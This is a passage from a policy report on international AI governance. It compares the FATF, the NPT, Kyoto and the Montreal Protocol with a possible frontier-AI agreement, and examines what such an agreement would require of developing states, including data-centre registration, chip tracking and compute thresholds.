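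Poorer states bear most of the burden. The fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and only 40–70% of the lost inflows returned after a country left the grey list, probably because banks are slower to rebuild a relationship than to end one. The nineteen countries on the list in February 2021 included Burkina Faso, Cambodia, Senegal, Uganda and Yemen, but no G7 country. Botswana took three years to get off the list, during which the EU and Britain added it to their own lists. Researchers have also linked grey-listing to lower aid and development lending, which could further reduce a country's already limited capacity.

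In 2024 FATF partly acknowledged the problem. It decided to stop prioritising the least developed countries for the review that leads to listing, unless they pose a significant risk. It also decided to give those it does review two years to make progress.

The FATF blacklist has been least effective against the governments that care least about Western banks. Only Iran and North Korea were on it in 2021, and FATF had faulted both for many years.

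Money can pass through almost any country, so FATF has to cover far more states than an AI agreement would. But the two may evaluate similar things. FATF assesses whether a government could catch a money launderer rather than trying to catch every one itself, and the proposal by Trager and colleagues would likewise certify each state's oversight of AI. Banks had reason to act on FATF's list without being ordered to, mainly because they feared American and European regulators. Chip sellers, cloud companies and insurers might treat an AI list similarly, but only if the governments that regulate them backed it. Speed is again a problem, since a full round of FATF evaluations takes nearly six years. An AI body would need to re-examine the few states with large data centres much more often than the rest.

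### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons while they negotiated on disarmament. All other parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

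The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty itself contains no penalty. If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports this to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. In practice, the Council's permanent members can veto sanctions against themselves and the states they choose to protect. Nearly every state has joined the treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three built nuclear weapons.

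Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited the country's main nuclear research centre, but they checked only the material that Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that the programme was large and that part of it had been in other buildings at the same centre. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites and lets them take environmental samples. Joining it is voluntary, so a state with a secret programme can refuse.

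The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990 for invading Kuwait. After the Gulf War it kept them in place until Iraq could show that it had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) calls this the most comprehensive sanctions effort since the Second World War. The sanctions lasted until May 2003 and caused great hardship among ordinary Iraqis. The sanctions and inspections largely disarmed Iraq, but Saddam Hussein's government had concealed so much that others didn't believe it had disarmed, and the United States and Britain invaded to remove weapons that no longer existed. A government that has cheated once may therefore be unable to prove that it has stopped, which gives it less reason to stop.

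North Korea shows how a state can leave a treaty before penalties take effect. In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. In March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it ran out. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed it had to wait only one more day. Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, which has made no practical difference. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and the Security Council responded with sanctions, but North Korea had carried out five more tests by the end of 2017. The sanctions have made the country poorer, but its government decided that having nuclear weapons mattered more. China, its main trading partner, never wanted to push it to collapse, and in 2024 Russia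 vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

Iran is the best case for penalties, at least until 2018. An opposition group revealed in 2002 that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant, and the Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006. The United States and the EU added much heavier restrictions on Iranian banks and oil. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its enrichment, ship out most of its enriched uranium and accept close inspections. CNAS (2019) reports that this success made officials in Washington more confident in sanctions generally. But Iran also gained from the deal, which ended many of the sanctions and let it continue some enrichment. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually exceeded the limits and later enriched uranium to 60%, close to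 weapons grade. In the model, r represents this problem of being punished despite complying.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's overall record looks good. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, and today nine do. But many of the others never wanted them, and some, such as Japan and West Germany, could rely on American protection. The treaty worked best alongside alliances that reduced the demand for weapons. No comparable guarantee protects countries against a rival's AI.

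Poorer states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly for Article IV, which recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The IAEA helps them with cancer treatment, crop breeding and water management, but much of this programme relies on voluntary contributions. Suppliers of nuclear technology have also restricted exports of sensitive equipment since the 1970s. In 2008 they exempted India from their main export condition, which allowed it to buy reactors and fuel even though it had stayed outside the treaty and built a bomb. To parties that had kept their promises, India seemed to have benefited from refusing to join.

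Article IV also has a problem that an AI agreement would share. A country that learns to enrich uranium for a power station is much closer to being able to make a bomb, and Iran defended its programme by citing Article IV. Advanced chips are at least as versatile, so supplying them for hospitals and universities would also make it easier for a state to break the agreement later. Access to hosted models would carry less of this risk because the supplier can withdraw it, but it would also leave the recipient more dependent.

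Of the five regimes, the NPT is the most similar to frontier AI in the number of capable actors and in having a physical bottleneck, which is enriched uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons and advanced chips for AI. AI violations would be harder to detect, because the same chips can train a banned model or run a translation service, while weapons-grade uranium has almost no civilian use. A nuclear programme also usually takes years, which gave diplomats time to negotiate with Iran even after the secret plant was discovered.

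The most important difference is that the NPT lets the leading powers keep their nuclear weapons and applies its inspections and penalties to other countries. An agreement on frontier AI would have to restrain the United States and China first, and both could veto sanctions in the UN Security Council.

### How often economic sanctions work

Three of the five regimes rely on some kind of economic pressure, and researchers have tried to measure how often it succeeds. The best-known study is by Hufbauer and colleagues, who have collected sanctions cases since the early 1980s. Their second edition covered 115 cases from 1914 to 1990 and counted 40 successes, or 34%. The third edition covers 174 cases and still finds success in about a third. The success rate depends on the goal, the target's economic and political condition, and how governments carry out the sanctions.

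Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five, which would put the success rate at about 4%. He concluded that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the other cases. In eight, he found no evidence that the target had made the concession. Six didn't qualify as economic sanctions, and three were impossible to judge.

Pape's explanation is that nationalism makes people willing to suffer for what they see as their country's interests. Modern governments can also find substitutes for banned goods and shift the hardship onto opponents or people without political influence. This would all apply to a state that regarded frontier AI as vital to its security, especially as substitutes for foreign chips improve.

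Much of the disagreement is over definitions. Pape counts sanctions as successful only if the target conceded and no other cause, such as military force, can explain the concession. This is a fair test of whether sanctions work by themselves, but a strict one, because governments often use several kinds of pressure together. He also leaves out trade disputes, where he accepts that economic pressure can be useful. Requiring foreign developers to pass a safety test to sell their products would be fairly close to a trade dispute, while demanding that a great power stop its most advanced research would be much closer to the cases in which he found so few successes.

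Some failures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody expected the sanctions to change anything. Cato Unbound gives the example of President Reagan's symbolic sanctions on the Soviet Union after it shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. They may have satisfied public anger, but the researchers don't count that as a foreign-policy success.

National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) notes that both sides of the debate cite the 34% success rate, one because it is higher than sceptics had claimed and the other because it is unimpressive even if it is right. CNAS reports a more recent consensus that conventional trade and financial sanctions succeed about 40% of the time and most targeted ones about 20%. The lower rate for targeted sanctions weakens the case for sparing ordinary people by aiming only at AI companies or officials, although a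 chip embargo would hit something that matters far more to the target than luxury goods do.

Counting only the sanctions that governments impose also misses part of their effect, because threats may succeed where imposed sanctions fail. A government that expects to give in has good reason to do so before the sanctions begin, since it then avoids the damage. Those that hold out until sanctions arrive will mostly be stubborn. Bapat and co-authors, who include threats in their analysis, describe how newer research has persuaded many scholars that sanctions can work under identifiable conditions.

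Hufbauer and colleagues' list includes one case in which the threat of sanctions worked before anyone imposed them. In January 2000, officers and protesters in Ecuador overthrew President Jamil Mahuad. The United States and the Organization of American States threatened sanctions, and within a day the coup leaders had handed power to the elected vice-president. It helped that Ecuador was small and in a deep economic crisis, and that the coup leaders had barely taken control.

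Including threats can also bias the count in the other direction, because a government may threaten only when it expects the target to yield, and may quietly drop a threat that doesn't work. An AI agreement should therefore make penalties clear before a state commits itself to a forbidden project, because backing down becomes much harder once the state has spent billions on the project and defended it in public.

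### What five unlike cases can support

| | Paris | Biological Weapons Convention | Kyoto | FATF | NPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty** | Submit a national pledge every five years | No biological weapons | Emission targets for rich states | Laws and supervision against money laundering | No new nuclear-armed states |
| **Detection** | Reports, expert review, outside estimates | Voluntary declarations; no inspectors | Checked national accounts | Evaluation by other countries' experts | IAEA inspections |
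| **Consequence** | Questions and advice | Complaint to the Security Council | Deduction of 1.3 times the excess; no permit sales | Public lists that banks act on | Security Council sanctions |
| **Membership** | Nearly universal; US left | Nearly universal | US never joined; Canada left | Over 200 countries and territories | Nearly universal; four nuclear-armed states outside, counting North Korea |
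| **Results** | Lower projected warming, but pledges far too weak | Strong taboo; huge undetected Soviet breach | Most targets met; global emissions rose | Heavy pressure; effect on crime unclear | Far fewer nuclear states than many feared |
| **Poorer states** | Flexible duties; late finance | Light duties; disputed access to technology | No targets; some project income | Largest losses from listing | Peaceful technology promised, partly delivered |
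| **Capable actors, compared with frontier AI** | Far more | More | More | Far more | Similar |
| **Visibility** | Higher | Similar for small projects; lower than large training runs | Higher | Similar for judging regulators | Higher |
| **Speed of the problem** | Much slower | Slower | Much slower | Slower | Slower |

These cases can't isolate the effect of penalties, because the regimes differ in too many other ways. The Paris Agreement let each government choose its own commitment, while the NPT required most of its parties to forgo nuclear weapons, which only a few of them wanted. Five cases are also too few for statistical analysis, and they are probably not typical, since all five are famous.

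Comparisons within a single regime are more informative. Under the same rules and in the same period, Kyoto's compliance committee got Greece to repair its emissions accounts in seven months but could do nothing about Canada, because Greece wanted to stay in the protocol and Canada did not. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief, and exceeded them after the relief ended. In Iraq, better inspections revealed what years of routine visits had missed, although Iraq's obligations had not changed.

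Nearly every state joined the NPT and the FATF system, so penalties don't always keep states out. But they joined under conditions that would be hard to repeat. Most NPT parties had no bomb to give up, and countries outside FATF's standards risk losing access to the world's banks. Leaving out penalties doesn't guarantee that the major powers will stay either, as the American departures from the Paris Agreement show.

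None of the five regimes has used its penalties to make a leading power give up something it considered vital. Kyoto never bound the United States or China, FATF has never grey-listed a G7 country, and the five recognised nuclear powers are exempt from the NPT's ban. This doesn't prove that sanctions couldn't enforce a cap on American and Chinese training, but there is no precedent for it among these regimes.

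## What would an agreement require of developing states, and which of it can they do?

Most governments that would have to join a worldwide agreement on frontier AI have no leading developer to restrain. They would still have duties, which depend more on a country's part in making and using frontier models than on its income. Kenya and Malaysia are both developing countries, but an agreement could require little of Kenya beyond incident reports, while Malaysia would need to register large data centres, let inspectors into them and watch for chips passing through its ports.

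### Five roles and the work they bring

A state can have several of the roles below, and its duties then add up.

| Role | Tasks | Law needed | Staff and skills needed | Developing states in the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home of frontier developers | License training runs; judge safety tests; report incidents in unreleased models | Power to stop a run and examine unreleased models | Engineers who can test frontier models; secure computers | China; perhaps India later |
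| Maker of chips or equipment | Record chips as they leave the factory; license exports; admit inspectors | Export controls on chips and chipmaking tools | Licensing officers; engineers who know the production process | China; Malaysia for packaging and testing |
| Host state | Register data centres; make owners check their customers; admit inspectors; shut a site down if necessary | Right of entry; duty to disclose chips, power use and customers | Inspectors; network and power engineers | Malaysia, India, Brazil, the Gulf states; South Africa on a small scale |
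| Transit point for chips | Check who will finally use the chips; stop illegal re-exports; share customs records | Controls on goods in transit; penalties for false declarations | Customs officers who recognise AI chips; financial investigators | Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates |
| User only | Run a contact office; report incidents; act against misuse | Duty on companies to report; computer-crime law | A small team that can investigate incidents | Kenya and most others |

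Licensing training runs takes the most skill, because officials have to judge a developer's plan before the model exists and the model's safety tests afterwards. Even rich governments struggle with this. Chatham House, in an analysis of why cooperation on AI has stalled, finds that regulators mostly rely on what developers report or voluntarily let them see. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million for its first two years, which Chatham House says is less than a major private laboratory spends in a week. Among developing countries, only China would have to license training runs today.

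Registering a data centre is much easier. The owner can state where it is, how many chips it holds and who rents them, and officials can check the answers against customs and electricity records. Finding out what a customer is doing with the chips is harder. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would send inspectors to the site. If an international agency supplied the inspectors, the host government would mainly need a law that lets them in and an official with the power to overrule an owner who objects. The obstacle would then be political, since few governments like foreign inspectors.

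Policing re-exports may be the hardest task for a state with an ordinary customs service. AI chips are small for their value, and the buyer named on the paperwork may be a shell company. Only two of the eight proposals include detecting illegal chip trade, and only two would require providers of computing power to check their customers. Developing states would have to do much of this work, so the proposals probably understate what an agreement would require of them.

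A state that only uses frontier AI has the lightest duties. Any government can name a contact office, but reporting incidents is harder because someone has to notice that an AI system caused the harm. For example, a hospital whose records disappear may not know whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent.

### India, Malaysia, Kenya and South Africa

India could end up in every role. It already hosts data centres and has begun to build chip plants. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists it among the countries with partnerships in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. The government also runs a public computing scheme, the IndiaAI Mission, and announced a national AI safety institute in January 2025. But in 2025 South Asia had only two large AI supercomputers with state backing, so the institute may have to borrow or rent machines for serious tests.

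India could recruit inspectors from its large software industry, so it could probably carry out most of a host's duties soon. Frontier testing would be harder. Stauffacher points out that higher salaries abroad draw the strongest researchers and engineers away from developing countries, and the pay gap would be even wider for those working for a regulator.

Malaysia has the heaviest combination of duties for its size because it hosts foreign data centres, handles chips in transit, and packages and tests chips for foreign manufacturers. It already has some of the laws it would need. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export advanced American AI chips from Malaysia or trans-ship them through it. Officials could also ask chip sellers for the customer-vetting records that American export rules require, but they would still need investigators who can trace a chain of companies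 across borders. It is reasonable to expect Malaysia to keep a reliable register within a year or so, but less so to expect it to catch most smuggling.

Kenya is mainly a user of AI. Its national centre for responding to computer attacks could serve as the contact office from the first day. Kenya was also a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, alongside much richer countries. Membership is little evidence that Kenyan officials can test a model themselves, but their reports could help others by covering problems that testers in San Francisco could easily miss. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that safeguards may not fit local habits. It gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that works through mobile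 money and local languages.

South Africa is a user and a small host. Stanford HAI records that Cassava Technologies announced a partnership with Nvidia in 2025 to build Africa's first dedicated "AI factory". Cassava chose its South African data centres for the first chips and planned later installations elsewhere, including Kenya. South Africa has a data-protection regulator, but its national AI strategy was still in development when Stanford HAI compiled its data. It also has unusual experience of intrusive inspection. It gave up its nuclear weapons around 1990 and then let the IAEA check its account of the programme. Its officials would have to learn about chips, but they would be familiar with the idea of foreign experts examining sensitive records.

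### China and the Gulf states

In UN negotiations China often counts itself among the developing countries, but it has the duties of a frontier state and the means to carry them out, including licensing training runs. According to the scientific panel, Chinese institutions produced 35 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 13 from everywhere else. Stanford HAI counts 85 Chinese AI supercomputers with public backing, about twice the number in North America or in Europe and Central Asia. Verification is harder for China, because Chatham House says it cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. An agreement that excused every state that calls itself developing would excuse China, repeating the Kyoto Protocol's mistake on a more dangerous subject.

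The Gulf states can pay for engineers, but they depend on American chips and on foreign companies to run much of what they build. The United States relaxed its chip controls for the United Arab Emirates, a Stargate partner, in July 2026 after the Emirates supported it in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline beside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). That suggests access to chips can depend on alliances at least as much as on how well a country supervises its data centres. A Gulf government could afford a good regulator and still see little reward for having one.

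An agreement that asked for the exact location and chip count of every large data centre would also require developing states to compile a list that attackers could use to choose targets. Stauffacher describes attacks on large Gulf data centres in June 2026, which the attackers justified by saying that the sites supported an enemy's military operations. The failures spread to banks, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. Developing states might share such a list with inspectors, but they would have good reason not to publish it.

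### Regulators, strategies and the count of 118

There is less evidence on regulators than on chips. Stauffacher reports that most developing countries have no dedicated AI regulator and that many lack even basic data-protection law. The UN's scientific panel cites a finding that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

More than half of the national AI strategies that governments adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, including Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica, according to Stanford HAI. But Stanford HAI counts published strategies and doesn't measure whether governments carry them out. It also found that governments in sub-Saharan Africa had adopted 71 measures by 2024 that require companies to keep data in the country. Governments in the region can therefore pass rules for technology companies, but the number of measures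 doesn't show whether anyone inspects the servers to check compliance.

Funding only one of the things a country lacks may achieve little. Stauffacher argues that most developing countries fall short in energy, computing, data, talent and capital all at once, so donated hardware is useless without power and engineers. A regulator needs fewer resources than a data centre, but it still needs both inspectors and the legal authority for them to enter buildings.

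In 2024 the UN advisory body counted 118 countries outside every major governance initiative, a figure that now needs updating. In July 2026 the scientific panel was still using it, more loosely, to mean countries not engaged in the main governance discussions. That claim was out of date within days. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* records delegations from 163 countries at the first UN Global Dialogue that month. Since the UN has 193 members, more than 80 of the 118 must have sent delegations.

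Joining an initiative is a stricter test than attending a meeting. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that 86 countries had signed the voluntary New Delhi declaration by 21 February, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) adds three more, for a total of 89. Only 75 UN members belonged to any of the initiatives in the 2024 count, so at least 14 of the 118 that belonged to none have signed something since. That leaves at most about 104 outside. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the original 75 may not have signed in New Delhi and other countries have joined the new Chinese-led organisation. Signing a declaration doesn't show that a country can supervise a data centre.

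### What their governments ask for

Developing countries' governments talk much more about access and development than about limits on training. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) is a fairly complete list of such demands. The Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries in Geneva, wants money for AI infrastructure, including a proposed Global Fund on AI. It also wants developing countries to control how others use their national data to train models, and to help write safety standards and evaluation methods.

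The South Centre asks for "interoperability, not uniformity" in regulation, so that each country can choose rules that suit its conditions. That is much closer to a set of minimum commitments than to uniform rules. But it also wants mandatory knowledge sharing and technology transfer, along with technical assistance and outcomes that auditors can check. In effect, developing countries would have discretion over their own rules, while the countries that have the technology would have firm duties. Negotiators from rich countries may find this one-sided, but many poorer states believe the Non-Proliferation Treaty was one-sided in the other direction, giving them firm inspection duties in return for vague promises of help.

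Costa Rica suggested that willing states reach "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). This would include common terms, comparable risk categories, incident reports that other countries' systems can read, and methods for testing models in several languages. A state with a few competent officials could do most of this. Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa, which also fits the demand for cooperation among developing countries.

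CADE says the Global Dialogue's co-chairs noted calls to go beyond access and build the ability to develop and govern AI. But Chatham House's analysis of stalled cooperation finds that many countries in the Global South put access to infrastructure, data and computing power ahead of writing their own rules. China has promised to fund 5,000 AI research projects, along with training programmes and cooperation centres, as part of a five-year commitment to developing countries. An agreement that offered them only inspections and reporting forms would compare badly with that offer.

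One of the South Centre's requests is to promote open-source AI, because local developers can adapt it and no foreign supplier can take it away. That request conflicts with safety, since nobody can withdraw an open model after finding that it helps people make weapons. A compromise could encourage the release of most models and restrict only those that fail agreed tests for dangerous abilities. But the governments asking for open models would want a say in those tests, and few of them have the staff to argue about the results.

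The South Centre's statement does not mention penalties or a cap on training, so it is not evidence of opposition to either. A government with no prospect of training a frontier model may have no position on who should.

### Can an agreement ignore their capacity?

There is a reasonable argument that developing states' limited capacity to regulate AI matters little for frontier AI. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%, according to the scientific panel. All other countries, including Japan, the EU members and the Gulf states, shared the remaining 10%. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation behind frontier models in an Epoch AI database. If those two countries enforced a cap at home and a few host states cooperated,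 the lack of an AI regulator in most other countries might hardly matter.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. This is well below the 15% of large-cluster computing power located in China, partly because the two estimates cover different sets of chips. Neither figure includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. This renting is why the United States has started to care about data centres in Malaysia.

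The argument is strongest for a ban on the largest training runs in the next year or two. It weakens if data centres move, which they can do. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models the returns on data centres and concludes that how quickly a site gets power matters most, while energy prices and tax breaks matter much less. A country with spare electricity and fast permits could therefore attract frontier projects even if it had few engineers. But this favours places like the Gulf over the poorest states. Data centres need enormous, uninterrupted supplies of power, and as Stauffacher notes, hundreds of millions of people in developing regions still have no basic electricity.

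Developers might also split one training run across several sites. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* found that the power needs of the leading machines had doubled every 13 months, and suggested that companies may train across distant sites because a single local grid cannot supply enough. That would let a country with a modest grid host part of a frontier run. Its regulator might see an ordinary medium-sized data centre, and only someone able to follow the traffic between sites would know it was part of a larger run.

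Open-weight models, which anyone can download, spread much faster than data centres. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one, Kimi K3, in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The ranking company Artificial Analysis has placed it well below the best American models, so MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's description of it as their match looks generous, but it is still very capable. At one byte per parameter, it would fit in the memory of about 35 Nvidia H100 chips, which a university or a criminal group could rent in almost any country.

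Open weights give every state a reason to be able to investigate misuse, but not to be able to license training. The most important decision is whether to release the weights, and the developer's home government is best placed to control it. After release, other governments can only deal with the consequences, and the panel warns that countries in the Global South have less capacity to do so.

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, makes a related objection to agreements among a few allies, arguing that verification has to reach the places where the risks are. Many developing countries have weak cyber defences and hospitals with little spare capacity. Ryan wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks to help set the standards for testing and reporting. That is a good case for their participation, but being exposed to a risk doesn't necessarily make a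 state useful for detecting it, since a country that has never hosted AI chips could still suffer badly from an engineered epidemic.

### The enforcement breaking point

The most serious reply is that the cost of a given capability is falling, which could eventually make almost every state part of the problem. To analyze this, Koopmanschap and Barten proposed in July 2026 to look for each policy's enforcement breaking point, the compute threshold at which the policy stops working. A policy that could easily enforce a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP might be useless at 10²³.

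They divide enforcement into three jobs, which correspond roughly to the roles above. Inspectors have to make sure that monitored data centres follow the rules, which involves developers' home states and host states. Chipmakers and transit states have to get every new chip into a monitored data centre. Somebody also has to find the chips already outside the system, which could be in any country.

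The first two jobs get more expensive as the threshold falls, but they don't suddenly become impossible. Inspectors check each monitored chip individually, and in the worst case the operator can cut the power. Few companies make the leading chips and their most important components, so governments could count new chips at the factory or even stop production. Finding hidden sites is different, because the smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building.

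The last column below, which is not from Koopmanschap and Barten, starts from a capability that takes 100,000 H100 chips today and applies the MIRI draft's estimate that the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year. It assumes that training time stays the same.

| Size of site, in H100 chips | Power | What gives it away | When the capability fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large building and power supply; difficult to hide | Now |
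| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, unusual on a building this size | After about 2 years |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | After about 4 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container | After about 6 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that sites with fewer than around 10,000 chips are hard to detect even when nobody is trying to hide them. If someone is hiding them, the researchers cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips either. They cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Even 10,000 data centres would average about 50 for each UN member, although the real distribution is surely very uneven.

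The host government's help matters more for detecting smaller data centres. A foreign power can photograph a large data centre from orbit without asking anyone. For a smaller one, it needs permission to fly over for a closer look, and the local electricity company's help to search power records. Those records are of little use for finding the smallest sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power. Finding these sites depends on sales records, informants and on-site inspections, all of which work better with a competent host government.

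The level of the cap also determines how many states an agreement must rely on today. The MIRI researchers propose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. By their figures, 16 H100 chips would take about two years to perform that much computation, so anyone with 100 chips, in any country, could break the agreement's central rule in about four months. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the bottom of Stauffacher's range, would take 10,000 chips about four months. An agreement with that cap could rely for now on the small group of states with very large data centres, while the lower cap would need working customs services and inspectors nearly everywhere from the start.

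These projections could easily be wrong. The two-thirds estimate may not hold for six years. The 10,000-chip line depends on a single study of satellite images, and the four sites that study missed were all smaller than 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may do better than the study did. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics chips and the legal and political obstacles to inspection, both of which could make enforcement harder than they suggest.

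It is also unclear what the agreement is meant to prevent, which affects how many states matter. If the danger comes from having more capable AI than everyone else, the relevant systems will keep needing the largest data centres, and the number of states that matter may stay small. If it comes from a fixed ability, such as guiding a beginner through making a virus, more people in more places can train a model with that ability each year. Most proposals are meant to address both dangers, so the number of important states would grow for rules about weapons but stay fairly stable for rules about the race to the frontier.

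Governments can slow that growth by tracking chips early. If every new chip went straight into a monitored data centre, the parties would only have to search for chips that were already missing when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips might currently have no traceable owner. Those chips will age, and a state with few engineers would have a much easier job if no new ones could reach an unregistered building. Customs work in places like Malaysia is therefore more urgent than setting up an AI regulator in every capital. If tracking starts late, local police and customs officers will have to search for the missing chips.

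## Can duties be fitted to capacity without moving risky development to weaker states?

If poorer states get more time to meet their duties, companies may use that time to do things there that are no longer allowed elsewhere. This happened under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty still succeeded because it combined extra time with funding, trade restrictions and a policy of offering help first when states breached it. The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement went further and let developing states set many of their own deadlines. Methods from both agreements could work for frontier AI, but neither agreement had to deal with a danger that could develop within a month.

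### How the Montreal Protocol joined penalties to help

The Protocol restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined it. Parties were barred from importing CFCs and the other chemicals on its first list from non-parties from 1990, and from exporting them to non-parties from 1993. They also banned imports from non-parties of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and aerosol cans. They considered extending the ban to goods made with the chemicals, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, but decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. A customs officer can't see how a factory cleaned a part, and would have the same difficulty with goods made using uncertified AI.

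A non-party could keep trading if it submitted its data and the parties agreed it was following the same rules. An AI agreement would need a similar exception for Taiwan, which makes most of the leading chips but can't join most treaties.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply with its controls if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the chemicals on its first list and stayed below that limit during the delay (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 5*). Rich countries had to end nearly all CFC consumption by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. The limit was loose for a populous country. With about 1.13 billion people in 1990, China could have consumed about 340,000 tonnes a year, far more than it was using.

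Some CFC production did move. As factories in rich countries closed, China became the largest producer, and smugglers brought CFCs into the United States from countries where making them was still legal. The parties responded in 1997 by agreeing to license imports and exports. In 1999 the treaty's fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC factories in stages. China shut most of its remaining plants in 2007, ahead of the deadline.

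That money came from the Multilateral Fund, which rich countries have paid into since 1991. China joined the Protocol that year and India the next, after the parties had agreed to create the fund. The fund reports a budget of $160 million for 1991–1993 and $965 million for 2024–2026. By the end of 2025 it had paid out $3.9 billion. It has supported more than 10,000 projects in 144 countries, including national ozone offices and training for customs officers, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. Countries that consumed little received only about 9% of the money that the fund reports by size of consumer, so most of it went to countries that used more of the chemicals, which were not necessarily the poorest.

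In 1992 the parties settled a procedure for breaches that also began with help. A party that expected to miss a target could report itself, and a committee of ten parties would examine the reasons and recommend a response. Responses ranged from help with money, technology and data, to a formal caution, to suspension of rights under the treaty, including the right to trade in the chemicals. Russia warned in 1995 that it couldn't meet the 1996 deadline. The parties supported international funding for Russia but restricted its exports of the chemicals. Russia stopped making CFCs by the end of 2000.

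Developing countries had a further protection if they took every practicable step but still could not comply because promised money or technology had not arrived. Once such a country notified the secretariat, the other parties could not use the breach procedure against it until their next meeting had considered the case. In the penalty model, this protection lowers the risk that a state pays a penalty despite trying to comply.

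The Montreal Protocol's results are excellent by the standards of international treaties. Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, and the ozone layer is recovering, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) notes that developing countries are ahead of schedule in cutting HCFCs, the less damaging chemicals that replaced many CFCs. But governments' reports don't always match measurements of the air. In 2018 scientists found that somebody was making a banned CFC years after the deadline, and later traced much of it to eastern China. KT Press describes a similar gap today for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas.

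### Why AI is a harder case than the ozone layer

Companies developed substitutes for most uses of CFCs within a few years, so countries could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell the substitutes. A country that gives up the next frontier model can use existing models for many purposes, but they won't give it the lead it wanted. CFCs also had little military value, so governments had less reason to fear that a rival would gain power by cheating.

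The small number of producers is more encouraging, because regulators can concentrate on a few companies, as they could with CFCs. However, delaying developing countries' obligations was much safer for ozone than it would be for AI. Ozone damage builds up over many years and depends on total emissions across all countries. Developing countries used only a small share of the chemicals at first, so their extra decade slowed the recovery without preventing it. If a single AI system could cause a catastrophe, one exempt training run might be enough to produce that system.

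Paying for the transition would be harder too. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would cost $3.1 billion. The Multilateral Fund's payments over more than three decades would buy the chips for one large cluster, with little left for the building and its power supply. A fund of that size could pay for many inspectors and training courses, but not for a frontier data centre in every region.

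### Letting each state choose its own dates

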